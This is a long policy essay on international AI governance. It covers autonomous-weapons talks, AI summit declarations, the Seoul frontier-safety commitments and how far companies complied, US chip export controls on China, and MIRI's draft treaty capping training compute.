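Supporters of gradual diplomacy can point to the Vienna Convention on ozone and the voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents, both of which led to stronger agreements within a few years. On this view, a weak text settles definitions, brings officials together regularly and gives them something to build on when the politics change. The Geneva talks have made some progress of this kind, moving from general principles in 2019 to a mandate to write an instrument.

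Critics reply that a weak agreement can take the place of a strong one. Governments can point to continuing talks as proof that they are acting, and countries that want a treaty spend their time in a forum where their opponents have a veto. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the November decision "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years", according to Løvold.

More countries backed the 2026 resolution than the milder one of the year before, so there is no sign in the votes that supporters have lost interest. But the mandate takes two years, and time matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for CFCs. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, although armies have not deployed them widely. Wider use would make a ban harder to agree on, as it did for landmines.

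The countries with the most to give up have also not moved closer to a treaty on autonomous weapons, unlike DuPont, which came to support one on CFCs. The United States has gone from supporting the UN resolutions on these weapons to opposing them, and Russia has opposed them from the start.

The Council of Europe convention gives less support to the critics. It could not have displaced a stricter treaty on frontier models, because nobody was negotiating one, and its parties could later add protocols with more specific rules. But they can hardly build on the convention until it takes effect, and it does not commit them to stricter limits later.

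Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one outside the CCW. After CCW members failed to agree on a landmine ban, Canada led separate negotiations that produced the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and a similar process produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The landmine ban still required real changes from many of its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But in 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to withdraw because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

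An autonomous weapons treaty that the great powers don't join could still restrain the many smaller countries that can build or buy armed drones. A similar treaty on frontier models would achieve much less, because most of the companies that train them are in the United States and China.

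## Summit declarations and company safety pledges

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding international limit on frontier models, but both have signed declarations about them. Governments have issued such declarations at AI summits since 2023, and companies have made safety pledges, often at the same events. None of these declarations or pledges is legally binding. But in 2024 leading developers promised not to build models that they could not make safe enough, which goes further on paper than any AI treaty.

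### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the EU (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* encourages developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

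The next day a smaller group of governments and companies issued a statement on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China. Four developers agreed at the summit to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of the four had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

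Companies made the most detailed pledge so far at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Governments aimed to develop proposals on severe risks before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the closing statement of that next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds for severe risk. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain declined. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The statement required almost nothing, so the refusals don't show whether either country would accept a real limit.

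The United States signed again in February 2026, when 86 countries and two international organisations backed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Companies there made voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had urgently discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors, but none of this reached the official outcome.

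The number of signatories tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, partly because Britain had invited only a selected group. But the subject also changed, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, as Singh notes in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. The summits therefore give little reason to hope that weak declarations gradually become stronger.

### The G7 code and the UN forums

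The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 commitments cover subjects such as risk management, data protection and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies have not signed the code, although they did sign some national pledges. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code. It publishes the answers but does not grade them.

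The United Nations has two newer forums. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and it published a preliminary report in July 2026, according to the United Nations. Days later, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its two chairs wrote a summary of the meeting, and the next one will take place in New York in May 2027 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes that military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate.

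Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the Global Dialogue has no limits to tighten when its scientists report new findings.

The table compares what each text would require and how anyone could break it.

| | Who made the promise | Main promise | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley declaration, 2023** | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on AI risks and encourage openness | Hard to define |
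| **G7 code, 2023** | G7 governments, for companies to adopt | Manage risks and report on them | For a company that says it follows the code, ignoring it or reporting falsely |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and build no model above its risk thresholds | Publishing no framework, or building or releasing such a model |
| **Paris statement, 2025** | About 60 countries | Promote inclusive and sustainable AI | Hard to define |
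| **New Delhi declaration, 2026** | 86 countries and two organisations | Promote secure AI with shared benefits | Hard to define |
| **New Delhi company commitments, 2026** | Leading American, Indian and other developers | Publish usage data and test in more languages | Doing neither |
| **UN Global Dialogue, 2026** | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure:

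1. The company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also explains how it chose them and gives examples.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
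4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that its precautions bring the remaining risk back below it. If no precautions can do that, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at models that would significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, and tests show that a new model can do this. The developer adds filters that block dangerous requests. If expert testers can't get around the filters, it may release the model. If the testers keep getting around them, it has to hold the model back. If the model is dangerous even when kept inside the company, for instance because spies could steal the weights, the developer has to stop developing it.

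The remaining paragraphs commit companies to invest in these methods, assign staff to them, report publicly on what they do and explain what role outsiders play. Companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

The fourth step would make a deep agreement if the thresholds were strict, because it covers development as well as release and has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether its precautions are good enough. It can also change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. A company whose next model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and claim to have kept its word. Outsiders can easily check only the obligation to publish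 a safety framework by the Paris summit.

### How far companies have kept their pledges

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of these frameworks. According to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026. Both companies clearly broke their pledges, and neither faced a formal penalty.

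Other companies were late. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not finish its framework until August 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but published safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them. The commitments require transparency but set no date for reporting on a particular model, so both sides could defend their position.

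The most systematic study of compliance concerns an earlier pledge. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the White House persuaded 16 companies to make eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting weights and labelling AI-generated images. Wang and colleagues broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, nearly all of them quoted from the pledge, and looked for evidence of compliance in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76 percent of cases and settled the rest with their colleagues.

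The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated content, overstates compliance because half the companies make no image or audio models and passed automatically.

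These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which may differ from actual compliance. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing publicly about it gets no credit for doing so. The researchers also gave credit for any reasonable step, even if the company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

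A published framework can contain little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would have scored 54 percent, so higher scores were achievable. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the central promise made in Seoul. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, so an outsider can't tell what would count as breaking the promise.

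The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of conduct. In December 2025 it concluded that the practices of the eight companies it assessed fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and chose what to measure, so the grades are less neutral than a count of published documents. The grades are most useful for showing how the companies' promises have changed.

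### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

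Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasoning in full. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models capable of automating most AI research, it promises to delay in two situations:

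- **It has a clear lead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the models of Armstrong and colleagues predict the most dangerous racing. Anthropic adds that it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it does not commit to one.

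A conditional promise can make sense in a trust dilemma, but only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. If every developer promises to stop only when its rivals prove they are being careful, and none can prove it, the promises don't require anyone to stop.

Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, an exception the Seoul text does not contain. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. The companies can reply that the Seoul text lets them revise their approach openly, and Anthropic did publish its reasons. But the revisions remove much of what made the fourth step demanding.

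Critics disagree about how much this matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that only "statements of intent" remain, but he prefers an open retreat to pretending the old experiment was working. He thinks the old commitments did improve safety because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. The new version suggests that Anthropic was willing to accept the consequences once it expected a pledge to hold it back while rivals advanced.

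### How a voluntary pledge can gain force

Breaking a pledge can harm a company even if the pledge has no legal force, most simply through bad publicity. Researchers and customers may prefer a developer with a good reputation, and regulators may watch a poor performer more closely. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public ratings for such reasons. Publicity has less effect when most of the industry backs away from its pledges at the same time, because no company then looks much worse than its competitors.

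Governments can also use their power as customers to promote safety, by buying only from developers that meet certain standards. But they can use the same power to press developers to drop their limits. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The refusal is among the clearest cases of an AI company giving up money to keep a limit, although the limit came from Anthropic's own policy rather than a summit.

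The strongest mechanism is legislation. Three jurisdictions have written safety frameworks into law:

- **European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce severe risks. Signing the EU's code of practice is one way to show compliance, and signatories must give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. Drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.
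- **California.** Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as one.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, requires similar frameworks from 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban.

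These laws turn a promise to publish and follow a framework into a legal duty, and they apply to foreign companies that sell in these markets. They do much less to enforce the promise not to build a dangerous model. In California, the company still writes the rules it has to follow, and it can change them if it publishes its reasons. Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so breaching its better-known voluntary policy would not automatically break the law.

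Safety pledges can also matter in negligence cases, where a judge or jury decides whether a company took reasonable care. Lawyers can point to precautions that the company promised or that its competitors routinely take. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks on a much larger scale than the harm to one user in this case. Liability also works mainly after someone has been harmed, and no court could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

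### Did the pledges change anything?

Companies may have promised mostly what they already intended to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the Seoul signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed frameworks before the summit. The Seoul commitments resemble those frameworks. The White House pledge fits the same pattern. The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, and the next eight scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was closer to what the first group already did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway.

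Nobody can know what the companies would have done without these pledges, but the sceptical account does not fully explain why nine companies published their first framework after Seoul, including firms in South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that had faced little pressure to write one. Legislators in California could then build on existing frameworks, which made it harder for the industry to argue that requiring them was impractical. Governments similarly turned voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents into conventions after Chernobyl, but California acted without a comparable disaster.

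The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the largest developers, now want to go beyond self-reporting. In mid-2026 each called for independent tests before release and for a single American-led body to set standards (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Like DuPont in the 1980s, they would prefer rules that also apply to their competitors.

It is hardest to show any effect from the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic did restrict access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, but a company has commercial and legal reasons to do that even without a pledge. In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, with added safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the release suspended on national security grounds.

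## Chip export controls: limits imposed without the rival's consent

The strongest limit on AI development now in force between states is the US Commerce Department's export controls. Since October 2022, they have restricted sales to China of the chips companies use to train frontier models and of the machines that make those chips. They don't require any American developer to slow down. China never agreed to the controls and has tried to get around them, so they hold only as long as suppliers obey them.

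### A supply chain with few suppliers

The two main parts of an AI chip are logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Logic dies, which are pieces of silicon packed with transistors, do the calculations. HBM, a stack of memory dies, supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, but it owns no chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single Taiwanese company.

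TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Japanese and American companies make much of the other equipment. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce nearly all the world's HBM.

Officials therefore have to supervise only a few large companies, each of which would lose more if the United States cut it off than if it gave up some Chinese customers. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so it needs American permission to make an advanced AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if no American company takes part in the deal. China can't quickly replace these suppliers.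 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

### Four years of changing rules

The United States has changed its controls often, and not always in the same direction.

| | American decision | Result for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Limits on fast chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia stopped selling its best chips and made versions with slower links between chips |
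| **October 2023** | Stricter limits on chips | Nvidia stopped selling those versions and designed the H20 |
| **December 2024** | Limits on HBM | Chinese chip designers lost most of their legal supply of foreign HBM |
| **April 2025** | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| **July 2025** | Promise to grant H20 licences | Sales could resume, but China restricted purchases |
| **January 2026** | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Sales of a much stronger chip became possible |
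| **November 2026** | Limits on data centres abroad | Chinese companies can no longer freely rent large numbers of chips |

The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 rules as an attempt to close loopholes. Those rules set limits starting at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 came in just below that. The H20 was too slow to be good for training, but its fast memory made it useful for running finished models.

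In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and controlled the export of some models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement left it unclear which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have taken advantage of this to buy top chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later the Commerce Department clarified that these sales had needed licences since 2023. However, its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security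 (2026), let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they had.

The administration also began to charge for access to the Chinese market. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales there. In December President Trump approved H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China.

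The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, below the limit of 21,000 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia's newer B300, at about 54,000, is far above it. Sellers also have to show that exports to China will not delay any American order and will not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

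These rules controlled where chips were located, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, as Morrison Foerster explains. That equals about 760 H100s, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still rent chips to recommend products or posts.

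The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but revived part of it by requiring licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the seller reports them.

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The United States could not effectively restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment alone, because Dutch and Japanese manufacturers could take the customers that American ones gave up. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, but ASML still sold older deep ultraviolet machines that can also make fairly advanced chips. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment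 that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September.

The Dutch and Japanese governments had their own security concerns, but they also knew that Washington could try to control ASML's machines directly because the machines contain American parts. Outsiders can't tell how much each government was persuaded and how much it gave in to pressure. Their cooperation remains incomplete, since American senators have proposed a law to make both countries match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

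The three countries made no treaty, so each applies its own law and can change it without breaking an international obligation. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade, but a country could end the restrictions by joining and accepting the same limits as everyone else. The United States, by contrast, has not offered to restore China's access to chips automatically if China accepts limits on AI or allows inspections.

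### How much computing power China has lost

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does only about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would match the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's would match that of 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent using the figures in Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei.

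Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. In 2025 it relied heavily on South Korean memory and TSMC dies that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI assumes that it will use up those stocks in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

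Smuggling finished chips has helped China more. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Selling them is legal in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled in two ways. One adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each. Together they give about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is three times the computing power of all the H20s that China had bought legally before the April 2025 restriction.

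Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Even so, the controls seem to have kept China's share of the world's AI compute low. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). Smuggled chips, which that figure excludes, would add about 3 percentage points. According to a later estimate from customs records, about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to China, including chips made there, and 72 percent went to the United States. Neither estimate includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Some of the gap between the two countries reflects larger American investment, which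 would have existed without the controls.

### How far Chinese models are behind

On those figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate it takes about two years to grow sevenfold. In tests, the best Chinese models are behind by much less than the roughly two years that might be expected if models depended only on computing power.

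CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, which compared models only on cyber skills, found recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). The leading open models it tested were Chinese.

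In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)). But CAISI found it far behind them at exploiting software flaws (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). That result is less certain than the scores of other models because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By late November the lag could be as much as nine months, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

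Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods and with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios of the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. A gap of several months therefore doesn't measure what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* provides more direct evidence, attributing a delay in training DeepSeek's next model to the use of Huawei chips. But Chinese officials were encouraging companies to use domestic hardware, which may partly explain the delay.

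### Slowing China without slowing AI

The controls hold back one country's developers, but worldwide the computing power of newly sold AI chips still doubles every nine months. When TSMC can't make enough chips to meet demand, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell in China goes to a buyer elsewhere, often an American developer. The H200 rule protects American customers from delay, and its stated aim is to preserve American leadership in AI, which is almost the opposite of limiting development in both countries.

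A larger American lead could still make slowing down easier if rivals relax when they know they are far apart, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. But Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead would not apply if OpenAI or Google were close behind, even if Chinese developers were far behind. The controls could also make the race more dangerous if Chinese developers cut corners to catch up, as players who were behind did in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

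### Whether the controls help or hinder an agreement

Supporters of the controls want to give American developers and the government time to manage the dangers before China has equally powerful systems. They also see chips as something to bargain with. The United States could offer to sell them if China accepted a compute cap and inspections, much like the pact in *The IAEA Solution*. In this view, selling chips freely now would give away the United States' best inducement.

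So far, the United States has used that leverage to get other things. China controls most of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in products from cars to missiles. After China restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, American companies ran short. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to get Chinese shipments moving again. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms on its blacklist. China responded with much wider rare earth controls, which covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. The two governments then suspended these new measures for a year, and the American suspension ends on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Each had shown it could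 hurt the other by withholding supplies, and the truce they reached included no limit on AI.

Critics argue that the controls push China to become self-sufficient, after which the United States would have nothing left to offer. Some evidence supports this. Chinese officials questioned whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track or disable it, and discouraged companies from buying it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

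However, China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, long before the controls, so it would probably have supported Huawei anyway. The equipment restrictions also limit what China's money can buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But it also predicts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and only 11 times as much in 2028. If that is right, American chips will be worth less to China each year, so an American government that wants to trade them for limits on AI has reason to do so soon.

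A second criticism is that business interests and diplomacy shape the controls as much as security does. The government withdrew the Diffusion Rule after industry protests, and it takes a share of the revenue from chips it once considered too dangerous to sell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The government issued the November 2026 rule days later. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

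These reversals make a future bargain harder. If China accepted limits on AI in return for chips, it would have to trust the United States to keep selling them, and American policy on the H20 changed twice within four months. Mistrust of the hardware could be an obstacle too. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track exported chips, but Chinese officials who already suspect hidden functions in Nvidia's products might reject similar tracking as a way to verify a treaty.

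## A proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence

Export controls use the narrow supply of advanced chips to slow one country's AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to use the same supply chain to stop every country, including the United States, from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a possible agreement, with 15 articles and a commentary on each.

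Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that one built with present methods could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt the development of more capable general AI until researchers can continue safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models. This would be a very deep agreement in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

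### Limits on training, chips and research

The United States and China would lead the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides only by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day.

The draft caps the compute used in a single training run. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need permission, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Without this lower cap, a company could keep improving a powerful older model.

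The table shows what happens 10 percent below and 10 percent above each threshold. The times are for a hypothetical developer running 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed for 8-bit numbers.

| Training run | Time on 1,000 H100s | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **New model, 0.9 × 10^22 FLOP** | 2.5 hours | No report or approval |
| **New model, 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP** | 3.1 hours | Report, approval and monitoring |
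| **Older model, 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP** | 25 hours | Report, approval and monitoring |
| **Older model, 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP** | 31 hours | Banned |
| **New model, 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP** | 10.5 days | Report, approval and monitoring |
| **New model, 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP** | 12.9 days | Banned unless exempt |

Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It first gives the technical body access to its code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the company uses only methods on an approved list, and both must agree in writing before training starts. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. If the company wanted to run the same chips for two and a half days longer, its government would have to forbid the run. The technical body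 can grant exemptions, such as for medical software or self-driving cars.

These limits are far below current practice. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the ceiling for new models, and developers had trained about 30 models beyond that threshold by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that other proposals would start regulating training at levels between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect that developers will get more out of the same compute with better methods by the time an agreement takes effect.

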